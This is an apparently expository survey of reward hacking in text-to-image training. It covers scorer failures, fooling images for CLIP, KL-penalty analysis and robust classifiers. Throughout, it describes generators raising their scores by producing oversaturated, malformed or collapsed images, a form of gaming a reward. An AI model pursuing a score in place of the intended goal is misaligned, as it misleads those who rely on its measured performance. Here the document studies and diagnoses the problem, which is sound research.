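Hong, Kao and colleagues looked for malformed content in the most systematic study of reward hacking so far, published in January 2026 as *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. Their generator, Janus-Pro, is not a diffusion model. It builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. They trained the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters for about 3,000 steps, using only the scores, with four different rewards:

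- HPSv2, the preference scorer
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things named in a text
- ORM, a language model with image input, fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

Eight scores were tracked during training, including the ones being optimized. With HPSv2 as the reward, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score rose while the measures of whether the right objects were in the right places fell. Soon after 1,200 steps, the scores themselves began to collapse. With Grounding DINO or ORM as the reward, the object measures rose while the preference and aesthetic scores fell. Combining HPSv2 with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours stayed unrealistic.

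Hong and colleagues found that the effects depended on the reward. Optimizing for HPSv2 produced vivid, oversaturated scenes, while optimizing for Grounding DINO or ORM produced simpler, less varied and less realistic images with the requested objects in the centre. All four rewards led to structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, overlapping outlines, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

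To test whether the scorers detect such errors, they collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were made for the same prompt, and people had judged one clean and the other flawed. A scorer gets one point for ranking the clean image higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. In the table below, MANIQA and DeQA estimate technical image quality, and UnifiedReward is a language model with image input that was fine-tuned to score pictures.

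| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

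The accuracy of random guessing on 202 pairs typically varies by about 0.035, so HPSv2 did no better than chance. The aesthetic predictor did worse than chance, so it tended to favour the flawed image. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 gave the clean image 0.23 and the flawed one 0.29, while ORM gave them 0.60 and 1.0.

ArtifactReward, in the last row, is Hong and colleagues' remedy. It asks an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and compares the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no":

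$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

Hong and colleagues improved the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled images and without retraining the model. In each round, their method collects images that the model misjudges with the current question, proposes rewordings to fix those errors, and keeps the rewordings that fit the labels best. The question began as a single short sentence, and the optimized version mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles. Hong and colleagues do not describe a separate set of images for testing the final question, so 0.80 may be somewhat too high.

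They then added ArtifactReward to each training reward. The results below for HPSv2 are from WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

| Generator | Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro, 1 billion | none | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 |
| Janus-Pro, 1 billion | HPSv2 | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 |
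| Janus-Pro, 1 billion | HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.3000 | 0.5760 | 0.5470 |
| Janus-Pro, 7 billion | none | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 |
| Janus-Pro, 7 billion | HPSv2 | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
| Janus-Pro, 7 billion | HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.4255 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 |

Training on HPSv2 alone improved the small generator on all three measures but made the large one less realistic and less faithful to its prompts. A weak generator apparently has enough room for improvement that even a flawed reward helps on balance. Adding ArtifactReward to any of the rewards made both generators more realistic, but it lowered aesthetic scores wherever HPSv2 was part of the reward. Even with ArtifactReward, the large generator was less consistent with its prompts than it had been before reward training.

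These results are weaker evidence about malformed objects. ArtifactReward scores did not rise meaningfully when Hong and colleagues trained on the existing rewards, so the training did not remove the errors. It is less clear whether it added many. On a third benchmark, EvalAlign, training the small generator on HPSv2 barely changed the score for how faithfully an image depicts its subject, from 0.764 to 0.757, while training it on ArtifactReward raised the score to 0.930. All three benchmarks use vision-language models as judges, and ArtifactReward is also built on one. Hong and colleagues report no human comparison of the finished generators.

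### Fine, noise-like patterns

The clearest example comes from ReFL, a gradient method. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, found that ReFL raised ImageReward quickly but led the model to produce over-detailed images with high-frequency noise, meaning patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. Two of the three prompts printed with their examples specify a lot of detail, but none specifies noise.

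Clark and colleagues produced something similar on purpose when they rewarded images for losing as much as possible under JPEG compression. JPEG discards fine variation first, so the reward favours fine texture. Moderate training gave complex, busy pictures. Further training gave strong texture with little recognizable content, and one octopus had more than eight arms. The score measured what it was meant to, so the example shows what a generator can be pushed to draw rather than a scoring error. They also trained briefly on the CLIP score. The score went up and the images got worse after many steps, but they describe the damage only as lower quality.

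Noisy images are not always a sign of reward hacking. When Deng and colleagues trained DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts, it produced irrelevant pictures and sometimes meaningless noise, and its HPSv2 score on the training prompts fell from 0.2685 to 0.2464. They attribute this to unstable training. DDPO compares each image's score with the average for its prompt, and with so many prompts, each one came up only about five times, too few for a reliable average. DDPO also became unstable on 45 prompts when they removed the per-prompt averages.

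### How researchers detect reward hacking

The easiest check is a second scorer that was not used in training, ideally one that measures something the first does not. Deng and colleagues used HPSv2 and PickScore to check generators trained on the aesthetic predictor. Unlike that predictor, both take the prompt as input, so their scores could reflect the disappearance of the animals.

Scorers built on CLIP can miss the same flaws. If CLIP gives a clean image and a flawed one the same embedding, the aesthetic predictor and any other scorer that uses only that embedding must give both images the same score. HPSv2 and PickScore can detect some of these differences because their training changes CLIP itself. But both are trained on people's choices between whole images, so they may still miss a flaw that barely affects the original CLIP embedding and rarely decides which image people choose.

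In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the aesthetic score rose along with HPSv2 while the generator got worse at putting the right objects in the right places. Someone using only the aesthetic predictor as a check would have concluded that the images had improved. PickScore is more closely related to HPSv2 but did not rise consistently, so a related scorer can still be of some use as a check.

A scorer of a different design can also mislead. Wang and colleagues used UnifiedReward, which scores prompt alignment, coherence and style separately from 1 to 5. On the GenEval task, the alignment score rose from 3.30 to 3.45 as the pictures lost detail, because the prompts mention only a few objects and a picture with an empty background still matches them. On the lettering task, all three scores were lower after the Flow-GRPO run than before it. Coherence fell only from 3.76 to 3.71, though, while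 people's judgments of quality changed far more.

To make the trend visible, Wang and colleagues combined the trained score $r$ with the average UnifiedReward mark $\hat{u}$:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r\,(\hat{u} - 3) + 0.2.$$

Subtracting 3 magnifies small changes. On the lettering task $\hat{u}$ fell by 4%, from 3.43 to 3.29, but $\hat{u}-3$ fell by 31%. The corrected score was 0.449 for the untrained model, 0.548 after 160 steps of Flow-GRPO and 0.481 after 400, while the raw score kept rising. GDRO's corrected score also eventually stopped rising, and the paper acknowledges that its method does not fully prevent reward hacking. GDRO chose the constants for convenience, and left the alignment mark out of the GenEval version because that mark rose with the hacking. The formula can therefore suggest when to stop training, but someone first has to look at the images to know which marks to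 trust.

Detecting collapse requires comparing images with each other. Human raters can also miss it if they see only one picture per prompt. A measure of diversity is not enough on its own, because in Clark and colleagues' LPIPS experiment the images became more varied and worse at the same time. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* calls diversity considerably harder to evaluate than quality and introduces DivGenBench, a benchmark for it.

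### Do these failures depend on using the scorer's gradient?

Most of these failures do not depend on using the scorer's gradient. The best comparison is the aesthetic collapse, where DRaFT, which uses the gradient, and DDPO, which does not, both ended up drawing similar pictures for every animal. The base model, the scorer and the 45 prompts were the same, but other settings differed, such as whether training changed all the weights or only a LoRA. The gradient mainly brings the collapse on sooner. Clark and colleagues generated about 8,000 images in a small-scale DRaFT run, compared with 128,000 in Deng and colleagues' DDPO run.

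Oversaturated colour also appears under both kinds of training. It occurred when HPSv2 was the scorer, both with DRaFT on Stable Diffusion and with reinforcement learning on Janus-Pro. Images also lose parts of the prompt under both kinds. The evidence on malformed objects comes mainly from score-only training, but that is because Hong and colleagues studied only that kind.

Fine, noise-like texture is the failure most closely tied to gradients. Zhang and colleagues suspect that methods such as ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the scorer's gradient, and they propose reinforcement learning as a more robust alternative. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* compares reward hacking to an adversarial attack, using a generator trained with DRaFT-LV as its example. *GARDO* (2025), however, lists visual noise and extreme saturation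 as results of fine-tuning on rewards in general, not just of gradient methods. The evidence for a special link with gradients consists largely of example images. A direct test would train the same generator against the same scorer, once with the scorer's gradient and once with reinforcement learning, stop at equal scores, and measure the fine texture in the images.

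## Why do ordinary scorers give high marks to bad images?

A bad image can get a high score in three ways. Tiny, coordinated pixel changes can add up to a large change in the score, as they do in adversarial examples. The scorer can also have learned a preference that people share only up to a point, or can be scoring a kind of image that was missing from its training data. Finally, training maximizes only the average score, which causes problems even with a perfect scorer. All three problems can occur in one training run, but each needs a different remedy.

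### Adversarial directions

Moving each of the $n = 150{,}528$ values of a 224-by-224 image by only 1/255 can raise a score a lot if every value moves in the right direction. A linear scorer, which multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results, shows how much the directions matter. Suppose that every weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative. If each change has the same sign as its weight, every product is positive and the score rises by

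$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.59.$$

If the signs of the changes are random, the products mostly cancel, and the typical change in the score is only

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.0015.$$

The ratio between the two is $\sqrt{n} \approx 388$, so it grows with the number of inputs. Even the best of a million random patterns would raise the score by only about 0.007.

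A scorer with this weakness can look reliable in ordinary tests because random noise barely moves the score, and an ordinary photograph is very unlikely to contain the one pattern that lines up with all the weights. Gradient ascent finds that pattern immediately, because the input gradient of a linear scorer is its list of weights. Real scorers are not linear, but the same contrast explains why following the gradient can raise their scores when random changes do not.

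Training may produce a scorer that responds to such patterns because they carry real information. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in an image is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by +0.01 in images that people like and by −0.01 in images that they dislike. Nobody could see a shift that is a hundredth of the noise. But averaging all the values shrinks the noise to about 0.0026, so the average separates the two groups with fewer than one error in 10,000 images. Training a network to tell the groups apart would therefore favor using this average. Adding 0.02 to every value would then give a typical disliked image the average of a typical liked one.

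Researchers call such patterns non-robust features. They predict the label, but they mean nothing to people, and a small change can reverse them. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a 2019 result by Tsipras and colleagues that ordinary classifiers can easily come to rely on such weakly correlated features.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on real photographs in a 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a wrong category, then relabelled the image with that category. A picture that a person would see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these mislabelled images still did well on unmodified test photographs with correct labels. The changes must therefore have contained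 patterns that help identify real cats.

The same could be true of preference scorers. The training images for HPSv2 came from nine generators of uneven quality, and each generator may leave faint statistical traces in its pictures. A trace common in the better generators' output would help predict people's choices, so a scorer could learn to reward it. This is a conjecture, since Ilyas and colleagues experimented on classifiers.

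### Images that fool CLIP

Adversarial examples start from an ordinary image and stay close to it. A search without that limit can go much further. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that CLIP would match to many captions at once. They used ten captions, each the title of a famous painting with its artist, and searched for the image $x$ that makes the lowest of the ten CLIP scores as high as possible:

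$$\max_x\ \min_{k}\ \text{CLIP}(x, c_k).$$

Raising the lowest score keeps the search from settling on an image that fits a few titles very well and the rest badly. They tried three kinds of search.

| Image | How they searched | CLIP score with the titles |
|---|---|---|
| Each real painting, with its own title | no search | 0.27–0.33 |
| Started from random pixels | 1,000 gradient steps | 0.54–0.55 |
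| Started from an existing picture | gradient steps, with a limit on the change to each pixel | 0.45–0.49 |
| Made by Stable Diffusion's decoder | scores only, 18,000 rounds of about 31 images | 0.32–0.38 |

The image in the second row looks nothing like any of the paintings, but CLIP gives it a much higher score for the text "Mona Lisa" than it gives the painting itself.

Freiberger and colleagues explain this with the modality gap. CLIP's training should push the cosine similarity of a matching image and text towards 1, but even good matches reach only about 0.3, because image and text embeddings stay in separate regions. The group hypothesizes that this limit applies only to natural-looking images, and that an image unlike any photograph can have an embedding closer to the texts, and so closer to all ten titles at once. Two findings fit the hypothesis. The search that started from an existing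 picture failed when the allowed pixel changes were too small, and the fooling images became less effective when the group reduced the modality gap.

These images pose a different problem from the tiny changes in the linear example. They lie far from anything in CLIP's training data, so training did not constrain the scores CLIP gives them.

The last row of the table matters most for image generators. That search did not use CLIP's gradient. It changed only the 7,056 numbers that Stable Diffusion's decoder turns into an image, and it found one image that scored about as high as the real paintings or higher. The decoder alone therefore does not keep a search within the range of natural pictures. The experiment included no denoising, so it does not show how much protection the rest of the generator gives. The search also needed more than half a million images, and its scores were still far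 below those of the gradient search.

### Gradients that training leaves undetermined

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a mathematical reason to distrust some input gradients. A classifier first computes a number for each category $i$, the logit $f_i(x)$, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

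Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of each softmax probability by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. With two categories, for instance, logits of 2 and 1 give the first category a probability of 0.73, and so do logits of 7 and 6. The predictions and training error stay the same, but the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g$, and $g$ can be any function. Training on labels therefore does not determine the gradient of any individual logit.

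*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) examines heatmaps meant to show which part of a photograph led VGG19, an image classifier, to label it "soccer ball". After a change to the network that kept its probabilities the same, the heatmaps computed from logits highlighted an upper corner of the picture, but those computed from probabilities did not change.

Kawar and colleagues use the result of Srinivas and Fleuret as an argument against ordinary classifiers in guidance. But classifier guidance follows the gradient of the log-probability, which is

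$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j.$$

Adding $g$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ to the first term of the guidance gradient and subtracts $\sum_j p_j \nabla g$, which equals $\nabla g$ because the probabilities sum to 1. The two changes cancel and leave the guidance gradient the same, so this result gives no reason to distrust it.

Kawar and colleagues also argue that adversarial training removes this freedom, because the attacked training images depend on the classifier's gradients. This is doubtful, again because the attack follows the gradient of the training error, which $g$ does not affect. Adversarial training therefore produces the same attacked images and the same error with or without $g$. If robust classifiers are better for guidance, there must be another reason.

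Training does little to constrain a scorer on unfamiliar images, and this matters more when a method raises the raw score, as CLIP guidance does by following the gradient of the match between image and text without converting it into a probability. CLIP is trained both to pick the right caption for an image and to pick the right image for a caption. In the first task, a bonus that an image receives with every caption cancels out. In the second, the bonus affects the loss, but only for images in the training data. Neither task penalizes a bonus that appears only on images unlike those in the training data.

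The fooling image for the ten paintings seems to get high marks because the scorer uses CLIP's raw cosines instead of the probabilities CLIP computes in training. To get those probabilities, CLIP first multiplies the cosines by a factor that ends up near 100. The real Mona Lisa scores 0.32 for its own title and at most 0.19 for the others, so its own title gets a probability of nearly 1. The fooling image scores 0.54 or 0.55 for every title, so no title gets half the probability. Guidance by the probability of one caption among several would have avoided this image, though a search could still look for an image that fools CLIP about a single caption.

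Preference scorers compare two images for the same prompt, so a bonus that depends on the image does not cancel out, at least for images like those annotators compared.

Srinivas and Fleuret add a weaker argument that does apply to log-probabilities. A tiny wave, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, changes the training error by at most $\epsilon$, but its slope can be as large as $m\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and $m$ is 10,000, the slope can reach 10. Such a wave could make the gradient useless as a guide, but it could not explain a high score for a bad image, because climbing to the top of the wave gains at most $2\epsilon$.

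Their experiments give more direct evidence that ordinary training does not ensure that high-scoring images are good. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and treated $e^{f_i(x)}$ as a measure of how typical an image is of its category. On average, the ordinary classifier rated photographs with random noise added as more typical than the same photographs without it. Its 78% accuracy on clean test images did not reveal this problem. A classifier trained with a penalty on the size of its gradients tolerated more noise.

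### Learned taste and unfamiliar images

A scorer can also give high marks to a bad image because it has learned a visible preference too well. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that training a generator on PickScore or HPSv2 makes its pictures more cartoony, even when the prompt asks for a photo. This lowers the CLIP score, which measures how well the pictures match such prompts. The cartoony style probably reflects what people chose in the scorers' training data. A person choosing quickly between two pictures may well take the more striking one, and a scorer trained on such choices will reward striking pictures.

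People's choices are also hard to predict. The same paper notes that most scorers trained on large preference datasets reach at most 65–70% accuracy on held-out choices, and questions whether these data contain any learnable signal about how well an image matches its prompt. Some of the remaining error comes from disagreement between people. A scorer trained on noisy choices will learn the cues that are most consistent across them, which may not be the most important ones. This may be why HPSv2 fails to tell clean images from ones with duplicated limbs.

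A scorer can make similar errors even when the ratings are unbiased. Suppose annotators compared images that ranged from dull to moderately vivid and usually preferred the more vivid one. The scorer then learns that more vivid is better, and may give even higher scores to neon colours that no annotator saw. Ratings of neon images would correct this error, but they wouldn't correct a real bias, because the new ratings would have it too.

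*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, published in May 2026, offers evidence that training on different scorers damages images in different ways. It trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, a four-step generator, on CLIP, HPS, and two scorers that the same group introduced in 2025, ICT and HP. Over-training on CLIP produced blurred, pixelated texture; on HPS, oversaturated colours, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes; on HP, artifacts along edges; and on ICT, smooth pictures that lacked depth. Each scorer's pattern of flaws looked much the same under different training methods, and the paper concludes that reward hacking is systematic rather than random.

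A bad image may score well because the scorer exaggerates a real human preference or because it responds to a non-robust feature. Oversaturation could easily be an exaggerated preference, but annotators probably didn't like vertical stripes. A flaw that appears repeatedly is not necessarily a learned taste, because a non-robust feature belongs to the scorer and every search against that scorer can find it. One way to tell the two causes apart is to alter the image slightly, for instance by resizing it or adding faint noise, and score it again. If the score drops sharply while the image looks the same, the score depended on a fragile pattern. If it stays high, the scorer is responding to something more visible.

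The same paper also suggests that scorers which predict human choices poorly are more prone to reward hacking. On two sets of human preferences, CLIP was right 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP 88.5%. These figures favour the group's own scorers, since one of the sets comes from the same 2025 work. The paper calls this link an assumption, and its results are mixed. In a run with all four scorers, an automatic check identified HPS as the source of damage at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, while ICT and HP remained stable. Human raters also preferred the paper's own method over training on HP alone less often (61%) than over training on HPS alone (74%).

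The paper's measure of collapse shows the opposite pattern. It is the share of images that all four scorers rate lower than the base model's image for the same prompt. This share was highest after training on ICT alone, at 10.2%, compared with 9.1% for CLIP, 4.1% for HP and 3.1% for HPS. A scorer's accuracy on existing images is evidently not enough to predict how it behaves as a training target.

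### The objective itself

Clark and colleagues took reward hacking as a sign of flaws in the scorers. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* argues instead that the objective is flawed and would lead to collapse with any scorer.

A generator that maximizes the average score for a prompt, with no other term in the objective, must put all its probability on the top-scoring image, or on several images if they tie exactly. Suppose it draws two pictures for a prompt, each half of the time, and they score 6 and 7. The average is 6.5, and drawing the second picture every time raises it to 7. The same reasoning applies to any number of pictures, because an average can equal the highest score only if every picture drawn has that score. The result holds for any scorer and training method.

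It also explains why dropout failed in the experiment with 45 animals. Averaging a scorer's output over random dropout patterns still gives each image a single score. This average has its own top-scoring image, and the generator collapses onto it.

The paper calls this "the inevitability of reward hacking", but by reward hacking it means the loss of variety, and its proof does not show that the images get worse. If the scorer were perfect, the generator would draw the best possible picture for each prompt every time, which is a problem only if the user wants variety. The proof also describes the best solution for a generator that could learn any distribution. A real generator has limited weights and training steps, so it may stop well short of that solution.

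The usual remedy is to add a KL penalty with weight $\beta$:

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}), \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right].$$

The distribution that maximizes $J$ is

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Each extra point of score multiplies an image's probability, relative to the base model, by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 when $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

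A one-dimensional example shows that the collapse can happen even with a perfect scorer. Suppose a single number $x$ describes each image, and the base model draws $x$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The true quality and the score are both $-(x-3)^2/2$, so the best image is at $x = 3$. The optimized generator then draws from a normal distribution with mean $3/(1+\beta)$ and variance $\beta/(1+\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the mean is 2.73 and average quality has improved from −5 to −0.08, but the standard deviation, which measures variety, has fallen from 1 to 0.30. As $\beta$ approaches 0, every image ends up at $x = 3$.

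An imperfect scorer adds a different problem, because its score can rise while the images get worse. Suppose the base model is the same, but $x$ measures how vivid the colours are and the true quality is $x - x^2/4$. More vivid colours improve the picture up to $x = 2$ and make it worse after that. The scorer has learned only that more vivid is better, so its score is $x$.

This scorer works very well on the base model's images. The difference in true quality between two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $(x_1 - x_2)\big(1 - (x_1+x_2)/4\big)$, so the scorer ranks them correctly whenever $x_1 + x_2 < 4$. For pairs from the base model, that happens 99.8% of the time, far more often than any real preference scorer agrees with people.

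With the KL penalty, the optimized distribution is proportional to $e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{x/\beta}$, which is $N(1/\beta, 1)$ after completing the square. Its mean score is $1/\beta$, and its mean true quality is $1/\beta - (1/\beta^2 + 1)/4$.

| KL weight $\beta$ | Mean score | KL from the base model | Mean true quality | Pairs of the generator's own images ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 99.8% |
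| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | −0.25 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | −15.25 | almost none |

True quality peaks at $\beta = 0.5$, returns to its starting value at 0.25, and falls to −15.25 at 0.1, while the score rises throughout. The last column shows why testing the scorer on ordinary images does not catch this problem. The scorer never changes, but optimization moves the generator to images that the scorer ranks no better than chance, and then to images that it almost always ranks wrongly.

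Because the score is linear, optimizing it shifts the whole distribution of images without changing its spread. Bad images and loss of variety are therefore separate effects, even though one training run can produce both. A KL penalty limits both, but finding the best value of $\beta$ requires some measure of true quality, which the scores don't provide.

### Does each prompt need its own target?

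*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* locates the fault in a different part of the objective. Its team generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest scores differed from prompt to prompt. Many training methods nevertheless minimize a loss with one constant for all prompts,

$$L(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R^k(x),$$

where $R^k$ are the scorers, $w_k$ their weights, and $C$ a supposed upper limit on the total. The paper argues that for prompts whose good images cannot reach $C$, training pushes the score beyond what good images can achieve and so produces bad ones.

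However, the constant cannot be the cause, because training uses only the gradient of the loss, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Setting $C$ to 0 or to 1,000 would produce the same generator. The objective does push the generator beyond the range of good images, but because it has no stopping point, as in the vividness example.

A target does matter if the loss measures the distance to it. With $(C_p - R)^2$, where $C_p$ is the target for prompt $p$, the gradient shrinks to zero as the score $R$ reaches the target, and beyond it the gradient pushes the score back down. The paper tested a loss of this kind, taking each prompt's targets from the best of 50 base-model images. On automatic measures, it was no better than the ordinary approach, a weighted sum of all four scorers with no real target. With both, about 28% of the images beat the base model on both ICT and HP, but the share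 that got worse on all four scores was 6.7% with separate targets and 2.6% with the weighted sum. Separate targets did better with human raters, who chose the paper's full method over the weighted sum 80% of the time but over the version with separate targets only 69% of the time.

The full method beat both alternatives on the automatic measures too. But it also removes scorers that show signs of damage and matches images to targets in a more elaborate way, so its success does not show that differing limits were the main cause of reward hacking. Still, a target based on the base model's own best images gives the optimization a point at which to stop.

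### What could a robust scorer remove?

Adversarial training counters the small, coordinated changes of the linear example. In the toy case where liked and disliked images differ by a faint shift of 0.01 in either direction, an attacker who may change every value by 0.01 can erase the difference. A scorer trained against that attacker can't benefit from the shift and has to rely on other features, so its gradient should contain less of the pattern that ordinary gradient ascent exploits.

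Robust training protects a scorer only within a small perturbation radius of its training images, and the images that fool CLIP lie outside it. The strongest one began as random pixels, far from any training image, and small changes to an existing picture failed to fool even ordinary CLIP. A robust scorer may still extrapolate better to such images.

Adversarial training does not correct a preference the scorer learned from annotators, because it uses the same human choices as ordinary training. If annotators preferred the more vivid picture, the robust scorer learns to reward vivid pictures even under attack. The scorer in the vividness example is already about as smooth as a useful scorer can be, since changing $x$ by 0.1 always changes its score by 0.1. It still leads the generator to terrible images when $\beta$ is small.

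A robust scorer also doesn't prevent the collapse that comes from maximizing an average score, which can happen with any scorer. If this account is right, switching to a robust scorer should reduce fine, noise-like texture in methods that follow the input gradient, such as guidance and DRaFT. Oversaturated colours and near-identical pictures should remain unless something else limits the optimization.

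## Why do the gradients of robust classifiers look meaningful to people?

Changing the pixels of a dog photograph step by step to raise an ordinary classifier's score for "cat" soon makes the classifier nearly certain that the picture is a cat, but people still see the same dog under a layer of grain. With an adversarially trained classifier, the same procedure adds features of a cat. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) compared the two with the same limit on the size of the changes, and only the robust classifier's images resembled the target category.

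Tsipras and colleagues first reported the difference in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They plotted the gradient of the classification error with respect to each pixel and found that the plots for adversarially trained networks lined up with features that matter to people. Until then, researchers had needed additional techniques to get comparable plots from ordinary networks. Kaur and colleagues later named the phenomenon perceptually aligned gradients.

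### Making pictures with a robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this observation to make images of a chosen category $y$ without a generator.

1. Shrink the training photographs of the category by a factor of 4, fit a normal distribution to them, draw a random sample and enlarge it again. This gives a blurry seed $x_0$ with roughly the right colours.
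2. Take 60 steps of length 1 in the direction that lowers the classifier's error for label $y$.
3. Whenever the image is more than 40 away from the seed in Euclidean length, pull it back to that distance.

In a formula, the method looks for

$$x = \arg\min_{\lVert x'-x_0\rVert_2\le 40} L(x',y).$$

The classifier was a standard ResNet-50, adversarially trained on ImageNet with a Euclidean perturbation radius of 3. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, a change of length 3 moves each value by about 2/255, which is hard to see. A change of length 40 moves each value by about 26/255, a tenth of the full range. The search therefore goes 13 times further than the adversarial training did, yet the classifier's gradients remain useful there.

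The same procedure handles other tasks with small changes. To fill a hole in a photograph, Santurkar and colleagues raised the score of the right category and added a penalty for changing pixels outside the hole. To turn horses into zebras, they trained a robust classifier only on photographs of the two animals, then changed a horse picture to raise its zebra score. They also turned simple sketches into realistic-looking animals and sharpened low-resolution images. The sharpened images looked better than their score on a standard measure of closeness to the original pixels would suggest. They reached 21.53, only slightly above the 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a simple formula with no learning.

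The team also trained a horse-and-zebra classifier against a different kind of attack, which limits the largest change to any single value. This classifier apparently associated horses with blue sky, and using it to turn zebras into horses did not work as intended. A robust network's gradient shows people what the network has learned, which can be a shortcut. If a robust preference scorer had learned that people like blue skies, following its gradient would presumably add blue skies to images.

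Santurkar and colleagues measured quality with two automatic scores on 50,000 images. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier confidently assigns each image to one category and the whole set covers many categories. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. But on FID, where lower is better, BigGAN scored 7.4 and the robust classifier 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer between networks. The separate classifier is therefore likely to be overconfident about them, which makes the FID more believable than the Inception Score. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the robust classifier scored worse than BigGAN even on the Inception Score, with 7.5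 against 9.22.

These pictures are much worse than what a dedicated generator could produce in 2019, but they are remarkable for a network that was trained only to classify and that got just 45% of ImageNet photographs right.

### Smoothed classifiers and segmentation networks

Adversarial training is not the only way to get such gradients. Kaur and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, which makes a network $f$ more robust by averaging its outputs over many noisy copies of the input:

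$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big].$$

Averaging removes features that change quickly as the pixels change. It shrinks a wave $\sin(mx)$ to a fraction $e^{-m^2\sigma^2/2}$ of its height. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a slow wave with $m = 0.5$ keeps 97% of its height, while a fast one with $m = 10$ keeps about four millionths. Tiny, steep waves can make a gradient useless without affecting accuracy, and averaging removes them.

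Smoothing also comes with a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. If the smoothed network gives its top category an average probability $p_1$ and the runner-up $p_2$, no change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_1 = 0.8$ and $p_2=0.1$, this gives a radius of 0.53. In practice nobody can compute the average exactly, so one estimates it from samples and the guarantee holds with high probability.

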